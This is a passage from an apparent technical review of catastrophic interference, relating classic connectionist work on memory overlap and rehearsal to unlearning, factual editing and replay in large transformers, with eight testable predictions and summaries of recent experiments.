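Shared weights can also help a network recover old associations. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on 100 random associations. They then trained it on five new associations, which damaged the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the retrained ones. The result held even when they retrained it on only ten.

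The pairs were random, so the network could not have derived the unrehearsed associations from a rule. Training on the five new items had changed weights that all the old items used. Retraining on some old items pushed those weights back towards their earlier values, which also improved performance on the other old items. Recovery of unrehearsed items is therefore better evidence of a surviving trace than fast relearning, which general skill can also produce. Hinton and Plaut did not report a control set of random pairs that the network had never learned. Such a set would have shown whether part of the gain came from a general improvement, such as less extreme outputs.

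Their analysis uses a linear memory whose weights have received random noise. Two items with a positive overlap tend to have errors in the same direction, because the same disturbed weights contribute to both. Correcting one item then usually moves the other the right way. With a negative overlap, the errors tend to have opposite signs, but the correction also reverses direction, so it still helps on average. The overlap thus enters twice, once in how the errors are related and once in how far the correction spreads. For items of equal length:

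expected improvement in an unretrained item / expected improvement from retraining it directly = overlap²

Random strings of 0s and 1s have an average overlap of about 0.5, so retraining one item gives another about a quarter of the benefit. If we retrain 50 items, each of the others improves by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. Each retrained item gains 1 unit from its own training and 49 × 0.25 from the rest, or 13.25. The ratio of unretrained to retrained improvement is therefore 0.94, which agrees well with Hinton and Plaut's simulations of networks without hidden units. If we retrain only ten items, the ratio falls to 0.77.

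Centring the inputs on zero removes most of the overlap between them, and the expected benefit to one item from retraining another is then inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. But a larger network can also store more items, and if the number of retrained items grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, their combined benefit stays the same. *Fast weights with rehearsal*, an informal reimplementation by cybertronai, shows rapid recovery in a 50-dimensional linear memory with inputs of +1 and −1.

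The benefit is greatest at the start of retraining and then fades. In a linear memory where k1 and k2 have an overlap of 0.6, fully relearning k1 removes on average 36% (0.6 squared) of the squared error that random noise caused on k2. Further training on k1 does not reduce the error on k2 any further.

Hinton and Plaut wanted to use the effect to bring back old memories temporarily. They gave each connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decays towards zero, and the network used their sum. Retraining on a few old items set the fast weights to cancel the recent damage. When the fast weights decayed, the new associations returned. The recovery does not depend on fast weights, because the same analysis applies to a network with one weight per connection.

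In 2007 Jim Stone and Peter Jupp used the term "free-lunch learning" for the recovery of some forgotten associations when a network relearns others. They proved, for simple network models, that this becomes more likely as the number of weights grows. If unlearning disturbs shared weights in a similar way, retraining a model on a few of the forgotten facts could bring back others. But unlearning doesn't change weights at random, and if it moves the outputs for two overlapping facts in opposite directions, relearning one could make the other worse.

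Hinton and Plaut predicted that people would show the same recovery if they learned two unrelated sets of associations together and later relearned one of them. They knew of many anecdotes but no well-controlled studies, and they saw two difficulties in testing the prediction. After long training, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items, which would weaken the effect. The relearned answers might also come to mind so readily that they block answers from the other set, which would hide any improvement.

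## What these results predict for edits to large transformers

The mathematics and the small-network experiments lead to eight predictions about safety edits to large transformers. They concern relationships, such as which items an edit disrupts most, not rates of forgetting.

Several researchers have already drawn part of the connection. Hu and colleagues use the linear associative memory to explain why long series of edits fail. Van de Ven and colleagues trace forgetting in deep networks back to McCloskey and Cohen, and list correcting a trained network's mistakes as one use of better continual learning. *I-CARE* (2026), which studies unlearning in models that generate images from text, calls damage to related concepts "interference" and discusses it alongside catastrophic forgetting. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in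 Unlearning*, start from interpretability research. They describe the idea that shared structure makes unlearning harder as a long-held intuition in that field. They cite no connectionist work, although French made much the same claim about forgetting in 1991.

### The eight predictions

1. Collateral damage follows the overlap of internal representations, not topic labels. This is French's claim, and it comes directly from the overlap formula. Researchers can test it by measuring the overlap between the target and many other items before an edit, then checking whether overlap predicts the damage to each item better than its subject does. The overlap should come from the edited model itself, because a separate embedding model has biases of its own, as *I-CARE* notes. A correlation would still leave other explanations open, so Wybitul and colleagues designed a stronger test. They train six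 models on the same text, vary how far each one separates biology from other subjects, and compare the damage at an equal level of forgetting. The prediction fails if overlap does no better than subject labels, or if separating the subjects does not reduce the damage.

2. The damage fades with distance but does not reach zero. This follows from the distinction between shared features and crowding. The test is to sort other items by overlap, from close neighbours to unrelated text, and measure the change in loss at each distance. Almost any change to a weight matrix moves nearly every output slightly, so what matters is whether the loss on distant text rises on average. Some studies leave distant items out. *I-CARE* mentions one that looked at no more than four classes, chosen on the assumption that only semantically similar ones suffer. A sharp boundary beyond which the loss stays the same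 would count against the prediction, as would equal damage at every distance.

3. The damage grows with the size of the change forced on the target. This change is δ in the overlap formula, and French counted a large output error among the conditions for the worst forgetting. A clean test edits one fact towards several different answers, from one that the model already finds plausible to one that it considers almost impossible. The key is the same each time, so its overlap with other keys is too. The shift in another item's output should be proportional to the change, but the loss may rise faster, since in linear regression it rises with the square. If implausible answers do no more damage than plausible ones, the prediction is wrong.

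4. Damage accumulates over repeated edits when each edit ignores the ones before it. This comes from the formula for a series of edits. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, cite McCloskey and Cohen and use a similar design. They write twenty invented facts into a model one at a time, then ask new questions about the earlier ones. Twenty edits should typically move another item about 4.5 times as far as one edit does if the shifts have random signs, and 20 times as far if they all point the same way, so a series on one subject should do more damage than a mixed series. The prediction fails if the damage soon stops growing while new edits of the same size still succeed.

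5. Separated codes confine an edit but also reduce its wanted reach. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, pointed out that perpendicular patterns would prevent interference altogether but would also end automatic generalisation. A test has to score the wanted changes as well as the neighbours. O'Neill and colleagues provide a scale for the wanted changes, with questions that ask a model to recall a fact, recognise a paraphrase, apply the fact, combine it with other knowledge or contrast it with what is normally true. Better locality with no loss of reach would count against the prediction, unless the model separates only the right items. French's "prototype biasing" pushed the hidden codes of successive items apart according to how much their required outputs differed. A code of that kind could keep paraphrases together and move harmless neighbours away,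 so a tester should also measure the overlap between a fact and its own paraphrases.

6. Rehearsal protects the rehearsed items and others that resemble them, and items that the network generates itself can replace the original data. The sources are the similarity-weighted rehearsal of Saxena and colleagues and Robins's pseudorehearsal. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, add that if knowledge forms a tree and a new item overlaps with only one branch, rehearsal can concentrate on that branch. To test this, researchers can repeat an edit with equal numbers of random examples, examples similar to the target and examples written by the model, then test facts that none of the three sets contained. The prediction fails if unrehearsed facts close to the rehearsed ones survive no better than distant ones, or if the model's own text protects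 nothing.

7. Structured pretraining and spare capacity reduce interference. The case for pretraining rests on McRae and Hetherington's experiment. The case for capacity is weaker, because Kortge found that extra width helped with random patterns but not with similar ones. Researchers can make the same edits at several points in one model's pretraining, and in models of different widths trained on the same text. They need to keep the change in the target equal, or the effect in prediction 3 will distort the comparison. A wider model may also use its extra dimensions to represent more features, which leaves no capacity spare. Equal damage in early and late versions, or in narrow and wide models with the same number of features, would count against the prediction.

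8. Silence on a topic does not show that its trace is gone. Hetherington and Seidenberg established this for small networks by measuring savings. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, credits that early work and adapts the measure to a language model. One copy of the model learns an invented fact, a second sees the same names and answers without the fact that links them, and a third learns a wrong answer to the same question. All three then train on the same stream of other facts. Zhou reteaches the original fact to each copy and compares how much each gains in the first 16 updates, measured from its own starting point. The second copy controls for familiarity with the words, and the third for practice at the question. *Lost but not erased* (2026) counts the steps that speech models need to relearn a forgotten language, and swaps layers between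 models to find where the advantage lies. The prediction fails if a silent model relearns no faster than one that never had the knowledge and shows no other trace, such as a raised probability for the lost statement.

### Similarity and logic

In the overlap formula, change spreads only according to similarity, so none of these predictions implies that an edit will reach everything that follows logically from it.

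Hinton and colleagues give the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. People who learn this will probably think it more likely that gorillas like onions too. A network with distributed representations generalizes in the same way automatically, because the changed weights also act on the similar pattern for gorillas. The network usually has no information about whether the fact holds for all apes or only for chimpanzees, so training ties the fact partly to the features that apes share and partly to those that distinguish chimpanzees.

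Suppose a linear memory learns whether each kind of ape likes onions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each ape's code combines a part that all apes share with an equally strong part of its own, so any two codes have an overlap of 0.5. Teaching the memory that chimpanzees like onions moves its answer for gorillas from 0 to 0.5. If it also learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, the smallest weights that fit all three facts give 0.25 for gorillas. If it learns instead that they do, the answer for gorillas is 0.75. These guesses are sensible, but the fact about chimpanzees does not logically imply any of them. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to refuse one question and answer two similar ones should expect some tendency to refuse a fourth similar question.

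Learning true statements about penguins can damage a network's knowledge of other animals, even when the statements, such as "a penguin is a bird" and "a penguin can swim", don't mention salmon or robins. McClelland and colleagues explain that the network gave the penguin a code between those of the birds and the fish. Changing the shared weights to classify the penguin as a bird therefore made the network tend to classify fish as birds, and changing them to attribute swimming to the penguin made it tend to attribute swimming to other birds.

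An edit can also fail to change facts that follow from it. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should include it in a list of towers in Paris. But the key for that question comes from "Paris", and if its overlap with the edited key is 0.05, the output moves by only 5% of the change. If the key for another Seattle landmark has an overlap of 0.6, its output moves by 60%, although the edit does not concern that landmark.

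Similarity and logic partly coincide, because training gives similar codes to items that need similar answers. A transformer can also answer in steps. If it works out the Space Needle's country by first retrieving the city, an edit to the city also changes the country, even if the two facts don't overlap. If it stores the country separately, the old answer may survive. The overlap formula describes a single step, so it cannot predict which will happen. A good test would compare an edit's effect on items that overlap with the target but are logically independent of it with its effect on items that follow from the edit but overlap little with the target.

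### Where the analogy may fail

McCloskey and Cohen taught their network 17 new sums after 17 old ones, whereas a factual edit to a large transformer changes one association among an enormous number. Because a large transformer has so many dimensions, the edit's small effects on unrelated associations may cancel out, as Hinton and colleagues expected in 1986, even though such effects did not cancel out in small networks.

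The items in most small networks were separate patterns, but a hazardous passage consists largely of ordinary words and grammar that also appear in text on every other subject. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that unlearning methods penalise all these tokens without distinguishing the relevant ones. An edit to one subject may therefore affect another more than the overlap between them would suggest.

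Large models also have dozens of layers, and two items may overlap strongly in one layer and weakly in the next. Wybitul and colleagues measure separation in the final layer, while ROME's keys come from the middle of the network, so the result of testing prediction 1 may depend on which layer the researchers choose. A related difficulty, which Hinton and colleagues noted in a footnote, is that learning can change an item's pattern as well as its outgoing connections, and so change which items it resembles in later learning. Comparing the gradients of two items avoids having to choose a layer. *I-CARE* describes earlier work that used the cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients to predict forgetting.

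None of the classic forgetting experiments involved attention. An edit to a transformer can change both which words the model draws on and what it retrieves about them. Attention also lets a model learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* links the classic findings on interference to learning in the weights, so those findings do not show whether an edited model could still learn the removed knowledge from a prompt.

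The analogy with the early experiments is perhaps weakest for edits that suppress an output. Those experiments taught the network a definite new answer, and the error shrank as the network learned it. Gradient ascent only trains the model away from an answer, so δ keeps growing until the developer stops. Refusal training has a target, but it is the same for every question, so the shifts add up. A model might also learn to withhold an answer in its last layers while the stored keys and values stay intact. Prediction 8 would then hold for a different reason than in small networks, where new learning damaged the old associations.

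### Why pretraining could raise or lower the damage

Predictions 1 and 7 are opposed because pretraining can affect both factors in the overlap formula. Pretraining gives related items similar codes, which increases overlap, but it also reduces the change that most new items require.

If two items have an overlap of 0.3 before pretraining and learning one requires a change of 1, the other shifts by 0.3. If pretraining raises the overlap to 0.8 but reduces the required change to 0.1, the shift is only 0.08. If the new item contradicts what the network has learned, the required change is still at least 1 and the shift at least 0.8.

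McClelland and colleagues compared such cases in a version of Rumelhart's network that knew eight plants and animals. When they added a bird with the properties of a robin or a fish with those of a salmon, the network learned it quickly and hardly disturbed the rest. Most of the learning was in the new item's own connections, and the error vanished before the shared weights had changed much. The penguin took longer and interfered far more. They also analyzed simplified deep networks mathematically and found that a network can quickly learn the part of a new item that fits known distinctions, without rehearsal, but needs gradual, interleaved training for a part that requires a new distinction. Learning to refuse one question about viruses while answering a similar one may well require a new distinction.

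The two predictions would agree if Hetherington was right that prior knowledge gives new items more distinct codes. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues analysed networks that learned two tasks in succession and found that forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar, rather than most similar. They attribute this to a trade-off between reusing units and activating them. The overlap formula gives the same pattern if the necessary change shrinks as the tasks become more alike. With an overlap of s and a change of 1 − s, interference is s(1 − s), which is greatest at s = 0.5. But a safety edit often requires a large change even when the target closely resembles something the model should preserve. Interference then keeps rising with overlap, and the target's closest neighbours are disrupted most.

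The earlier work doesn't show whether overlap or the size of the necessary change has the larger effect on damage in a large model, because no experiment combined extensive pretraining, a contradictory new item and separate measurements of overlap and change. The experiments on structured tasks did not include contradictory items, and the penguin experiment did, but its network had been trained on only eight things. Researchers could make the same contradictory edit at successive stages of a large model's pretraining and measure overlap and change each time. Damage should increase with pretraining if overlap rises by a larger factor than the necessary change falls, and decrease if overlap rises by a smaller factor.

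## Controlled experiments on transformers: overlap, structure and replay

Even if the items that overlap most with an edit are also damaged the most, overlap may not be the cause. For example, the model may have learned those items less well before the edit. Researchers who train their own small transformers can test for this by changing how far a model separates two subjects, how far an edit moves an answer, or what the model rehearses, while keeping the rest of the experiment nearly constant.

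### Separating biology from everything else

Wybitul and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of French's claim that overlap causes the damage. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on the same 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and used selective gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects to a different degree in each model. *Beyond Data Filtering* had introduced this method for a different purpose.

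Masking reserves a small part of every layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. The training program then handles each text in one of three ways:

- A biology article runs through the whole model, but the program updates only the reserved weights.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switches the reserved part off, so the model learns to manage without it.
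- All remaining articles train the whole model as usual.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero after training, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. This model took 350 steps of retraining to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. A model trained on strongly filtered data took just as long, while a model treated with RMU took only 50 steps. The filtered model is the control for this savings test, so its slower relearning is good evidence that RMU left much of the knowledge in place, as prediction 8 implies.

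The reserved part also learns from unlabelled material. In a test with English and Spanish children's stories, the program treated a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, as unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Once the reserved units respond to Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changes those units, with or without a label.

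Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved part and used masking only to control the separation. They trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. They checked the separation by comparing the models' final-layer representations of biology passages with those of passages on other subjects. The biology representations were further from the others on three statistical measures in models trained with more masking, with the largest increase between 40 and 60%.

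Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from all six models with each of three unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text less probable, starting with the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while also training on a retain set. Weight divergence trains on the retain set alone and pushes all the weights away from their original values. RMU scrambles the model's activations on the forget set. They compared the damage at an equal level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology, which makes perplexity about 50% higher. The table shows how much less damage unlearning did to the most separated models than to the unmasked one.

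| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear difference |

The result for gradient ascent strongly supports French's account. The unlearning methods never trained on medicine, chemistry or earth science, so a retain set cannot explain why separation protected those subjects too. These three subjects had also moved away from biology, about two-thirds as far as the retained subjects had.

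Weight divergence probably benefited less because it never trains on biology text. Nothing steers its weight changes along biology's keys, so the distance between those keys and others should matter less. RMU's results are harder to interpret because it did only about a hundredth as much damage to the retained subjects as weight divergence did, and the model with 20% masking fared about as well as the most separated models. Wybitul and colleagues think the damage to the neighbouring subjects was too small to reveal an ordering among the models.

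The experiment also bears on prediction 5, that separated codes reduce an edit's wanted reach. Wybitul and colleagues measured forgetting on biology articles that the unlearning had not used, so the edits reached new biology text equally well in all the models they compared. Separation therefore reduced the damage without reducing this kind of reach. Prediction 5 allows for this result if the model separates only the right items. Masking does roughly that by using topic labels to keep biology articles together while moving them away from the rest.

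Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed properties of the models besides overlap. It concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which may make that knowledge easier to target. This explanation partly coincides with French's, since items that use different units overlap less. The models also started with different losses on biology, so the same rise in loss may have required different amounts of change inside each model. Even so, the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the differences in damage must come from the models themselves. A useful follow-up would be to train models with a penalty on overlap but no reserved units.

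### A ring of facts

The second factor in the overlap formula is the size of the change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* by training a small transformer on an artificial world in which they could measure how far an edit moves a fact.

This world has 2,048 numbered entities, arranged in a ring. Each fact names an entity's neighbour one to four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. Two more rings contain the same entities in different random orders. A transformer with two layers and a 24-dimensional residual stream learned these facts from random walks, such as "entity 1, four steps clockwise on the first ring, entity 4, two steps anticlockwise on the third ring", and so on. (The numbers are only names, so entity 4 can be four steps from entity 1.)

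The model recalled 98.3%, 93.7% and 99.4% of the facts on the three rings. It also combined two relations in ways it had never seen, with 79% to 94% accuracy. Its internal representations of the entities also formed a ring, so it had learned the structure behind the facts.

Nishi and colleagues then edited one fact at a time, moving an entity's neighbour one to four steps from its true place. In each test, one ring contained the edited fact, the editing method used a second to limit side effects, and the third played no part in the edit. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the model lost on the third ring with ROME and three later methods of the same family.

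| Method | Correcting an error | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 6.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

Using ROME to insert a single false fact two steps from the truth cut average recall from 97% to about 30%. Edits that replaced a wrong answer with the right one (first column) also did harm, although the new fact agreed with everything else the model had learned.

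The edits also distorted the ring of internal representations, which Nishi and colleagues call "representation shattering". They measured it by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. With ROME, this measure rose from 1.8 for a one-step edit to 21.9 for two steps and 28.7 for four. Among the edits that corrected errors, differences in distortion accounted for about 90% of the differences in lost accuracy. A large weight change could produce both the distortion and the loss, so this does not show that one caused the other. Nishi and colleagues do not claim a formal proof.

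The design is close to the clean test of prediction 3, that damage grows with the size of the change, because only the new answer varies. Damage did grow, but far out of proportion to distance. On a perfect circle of 2,048 points, a point two steps away is almost exactly twice as far as a point one step away, yet the distortion rose twelvefold. A threshold might explain the jump in lost accuracy, since a small shift leaves the right answer ranked first and a larger one does not, but the distortion measure has no such threshold. Another possible reason is that ROME searches for a new value only until the new answer ranks first, and an immediate neighbour may already be close to that. If so, distance on the ring is a poor measure of δ, and recording δ for each edit would show whether this is the case.

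Prediction 2, that damage fades with distance, did much worse. Recall fell by nearly the same amount on all three rings, although the model represents questions about different rings in separate clusters. But almost no facts in this network are far from an edit. All three rings contain the same entities, so facts on different rings can share a key. The entities are also crowded into 24 dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.20, compared with 0.016 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The result shows how far an edit can spread in an overcrowded network, but it is weak evidence about how damage fades in a large one.

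To see whether larger models behave similarly, Nishi and colleagues edited facts about the calendar in Llama 3 8B. The model represents the twelve months as a ring and can complete sentences such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". They used MEMIT to make 36 such answers one, two or three months too early. The further they moved the answers, the more they distorted the ring and the lower the model scored on a revised version of MMLU. The decline was gradual. Since the edits used the same prompts at every distance, the result is also evidence for prediction 3.

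The ring of months also became more distorted with the distance of the edit in Mamba 2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer. Nishi and colleagues then edited GPT-2 XL to move 25 European cities to other countries. Moving a city to the country furthest away in the model's representations caused on average 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest. That difference is small, and they call the result preliminary.

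### Replay with text the model writes itself

Prediction 6 is that rehearsal protects old knowledge, and that items the network generates can replace the original data. A language model is well suited to generating these items because it can write passages like those it learned from, whereas Robins's pseudorehearsal had to start from random strings. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether rehearsing self-generated text is enough to prevent forgetting.

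The first experiment resembles McCloskey and Cohen's. A transformer with two million weights learned four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding the numbers modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. In a second version, a frozen copy of the model, made before each new task, generated examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting.

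There are two ways to train on such text. Ordinary next-token training raises the probability of whatever word comes next in the passage. The alternative is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's:

total loss = loss on the new material + λ × KL divergence on the replayed text

Here λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the old model gives "virus" a probability of 60% and "bacterium" 40%, and the passage contains "virus". Ordinary training pushes "virus" towards 100%, while the KL penalty is zero as long as the split stays at 60 to 40. If the old model wrote the text, "bacterium" appears in 40% of such passages, so the two methods agree on average, but ordinary training gives a noisier signal.

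Marek and colleagues next trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Fine-tuning with the KL penalty caused the least forgetting, whether they applied the penalty to real pretraining text or to text the model generated. Next-token training on replayed text did only slightly worse. LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

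The choice of loss mattered much more when the replayed text came from another model's training data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose pretraining data is not public, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They replayed either text that the model generated from only a start-of-document marker or the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. With the KL penalty, both kinds of text almost completely prevented forgetting on three tests of general knowledge. Next-token training on the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay.

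Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token training on OLMo's data makes the model learn a new distribution of text, which adds to the interference. Pseudorehearsal, like the KL penalty, uses targets produced by the old weights. Next-token training on substitute text takes its targets from the text itself, so it may teach the model something new when it is meant to preserve what the model has already learned.

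*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), reports the opposite result for substitute text. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 models on 1,000 examples of a writing task, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, and repeated this for five tasks. General ability, averaged over six benchmarks, fell by 15.4 points. When they added one passage of public web text for each example and trained on it with ordinary next-token prediction, the drop shrank to 5.4 points, and the models learned the new tasks about as well.

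The two studies differ in their models, tasks, training methods and substitute text, so comparing them does not show why their results differ. Substitute text may both preserve old knowledge and disturb it, in which case it would help when the new task does a lot of damage on its own and hurt when the task does little. Their results for self-generated text also differ. Riemer and colleagues could not get varied enough text from their models for it to make a meaningful difference, so how the model generates the text may matter a great deal.

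The new tasks, Spanish, mathematics and Verilog, didn't contradict what the models already knew, so a model can learn them without changing its predictions on old text. An edit meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology has to change some of those predictions. If the replayed text covers the same biology, the KL penalty discourages the changes the edit is meant to make.

### When the network is full

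Replay can preserve old knowledge only if the weights can store both the old knowledge and the new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with six million weights could then store 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

They trained two models of that size on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with the KL penalty. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, a common guideline for making the best use of computing power, and it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, or 100 billion in all, and could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Changing the strength of the penalty shifted the balance between the two languages but didn't remove the tradeoff.

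Further runs varied model size and pretraining length separately, with the same target loss on Spanish each time. The shared target matters because a model that learns less of the new material would also be expected to forget less. At a fixed size, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, with or without replay, although replay made a bigger difference than size did.

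These results support what prediction 7 says about spare capacity but limit what it says about pretraining. McRae and Hetherington found that pretraining protects old knowledge, but their network learned only a sample of items from its domain. Pretraining that goes on long enough to fill the weights appears to have the opposite effect. Small commercial models may be close to that point, since Marek and colleagues report that some developers train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. But most of the models in their study had fewer than 50 million weights, and they inferred spare capacity from size and loss without measuring it directly.

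Riemer and colleagues found more forgetting in larger models. The table gives the average benchmark score before fine-tuning and the number of points lost afterwards. The last column gives results for fine-tuning that combined three passages of web text per example with a weak KL penalty on the new task's examples.

| Model | Score before | Lost without replay | Lost with one passage per example | Lost with three passages and weak KL penalty |
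|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 48.1 | 9.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 8.5 | 3.8 |

After fine-tuning without replay, the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest model had before fine-tuning. Larger models started with higher scores, but they also lost a larger share of them, 31% at 14 billion weights compared with 19% at 1.5 billion. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which forgetting also increased with model size, from one to seven billion weights.

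This contradicts both Marek and colleagues' result and the earlier finding that large pretrained models resist forgetting better. The training set-up may be partly responsible. Riemer and colleagues chose a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from trial runs on the 3-billion-weight model and used it for every size. A rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one, and Marek and colleagues found that high rates during fine-tuning increase forgetting. The larger models forgot more but did not learn much more, since scores on the new tasks rose by 2.3 points in the smallest model and 2.9 in the largest. Repeating the comparison with the best rate for each size would show whether size itself causes the greater forgetting. Until then, a large model's capacity is not enough reason to assume that it is safe from forgetting.

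In a linear memory, many small steps on one item shift the others exactly as far as one large step does, so the learning rate doesn't affect forgetting. Its effect in transformers suggests that large steps also change the representations. Marek and colleagues found that, past a certain point, lowering the rate further only slows training. With replay, they could use a high rate and the model still forgot little.

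### What replay costs and what it misses

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help a model learn new material, even though it takes up training time. They trained models with 150 million weights on web text and then on four million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new material. The gain was equivalent to 1.09 times as much new data for code, and up to 1.87 times as much for the other subjects. Replay also improved Llama 3 models with eight billion weights, by up to 4.5% at navigating websites and by 2% at answering questions in Basque.

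Replay helped most when the new subject had been rare in pretraining. When pretraining had already included three-quarters of the new material, more replay no longer helped. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* likewise reports that replay does not replace early exposure to a subject, since models pretrained on the specialised material kept their advantage however much replay the later training included.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) taught Qwen3-1.7B six sets of 500 facts in succession, keeping each weight change small enough that rounding would restore the original compressed model. Without replay of earlier facts, the model retained 19.3% of what it had first learned from the first set. When half the training material for each new set came from earlier sets, it retained 84.8%. But with replay it learned only 38.1% of the facts in the second set when that set was new, compared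 with 45.8% without replay.

The difference from Kotha and Liang's result may be due to how each experiment allocated training time. Kotha and Liang kept the number of steps on new material fixed and made room for replay by shortening pretraining or, in the larger models, by training for longer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, replayed facts took the place of new ones. Replay can therefore help new learning when it is added to the new material, but slow it when it displaces that material.

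Replay also fell well short of training on all the facts together. At the end of the sequence, the model recalled 31.0% of all 3,000 facts with replay and 12.6% without. A model that learned all the facts at once recalled 61.2%. Recall with replay was about half that of joint training, even though the replayed facts were themselves in the test. The experiment confirms that rehearsal protects rehearsed facts, but it doesn't test whether rehearsal also protects similar, unrehearsed facts.

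The shortfall arises partly because the model learned less from each new set of facts, with or without replay. Limits on how far the weights could change explain only a small part of this decline. When Liu and colleagues kept the permitted range of weight changes constant throughout the sequence, the model recovered only about a quarter of its lost ability to learn. They blame their training method, which does not easily move weights already near the edge of the range.

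They also found that the weight changes for successive sets were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.010 and −0.016, and concluded that conflict between neighbouring sets was not what slowed learning. But learning one set could still have disrupted the facts in another. In a linear memory, the similarity of two weight changes is the overlap between the keys times the overlap between the changes in output. If two facts share a key but need unrelated answers, their weight changes are perpendicular, yet learning the second completely disrupts the first. The cosine between weight changes is therefore a poor substitute for the overlap between keys.

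Replay may achieve more if it concentrates on what the model is forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that selects this material during training. Each step starts with a pool of old and new passages. The procedure scores an old passage by how much its loss has risen since training began, and a new one by how much higher its loss is than in a model already specialised in the new subject. The model then trains on the half of the pool with the highest scores. At first the model has forgotten nothing, so nearly all the chosen passages are new, and old ones enter as it starts to forget them.

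They tested the procedure on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a model with 12 billion weights whose original training data was available. When they trained it on legal text with a fixed 10% share of replay, its loss on general text rose by 0.125. With replay on demand, the loss rose by only 0.071, or 43% less, and the model learned the legal material equally well. Its benchmark scores fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

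Fixed replay reduced forgetting but left it uneven. Thede and colleagues trained the same model on German and compared categories of general knowledge. A category that lost one point more than another without replay still lost 0.93 points more with 17% fixed replay, and 0.78 points more with 32%. Replay on demand reduced this difference to 0.39 points while using 24% replay. Under fixed replay, the average loss could therefore look acceptable even when the most vulnerable knowledge was poorly protected.

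Replay on demand resembles the similarity-weighted rehearsal of Saxena and colleagues, who also gave more practice to the items most at risk. But they chose those items in advance by overlap, whereas replay on demand begins only after damage appears. Thede and colleagues did not report whether the categories that degraded most were those whose representations overlapped most with German or legal text. If they were, a developer could use overlap to choose what to replay before training begins.

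The procedure also needs replay text that resembles what the model originally learned. Qwen3.5-9B's pretraining data is not public, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data instead. At equal learning of legal material, loss on that general text still rose less with replay on demand (0.031) than with 10% fixed replay (0.075). The advantage of replay on demand was smaller on benchmark tasks, probably because the substitute text reflected less accurately what Qwen was forgetting.

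## Measurements of language models after factual edits

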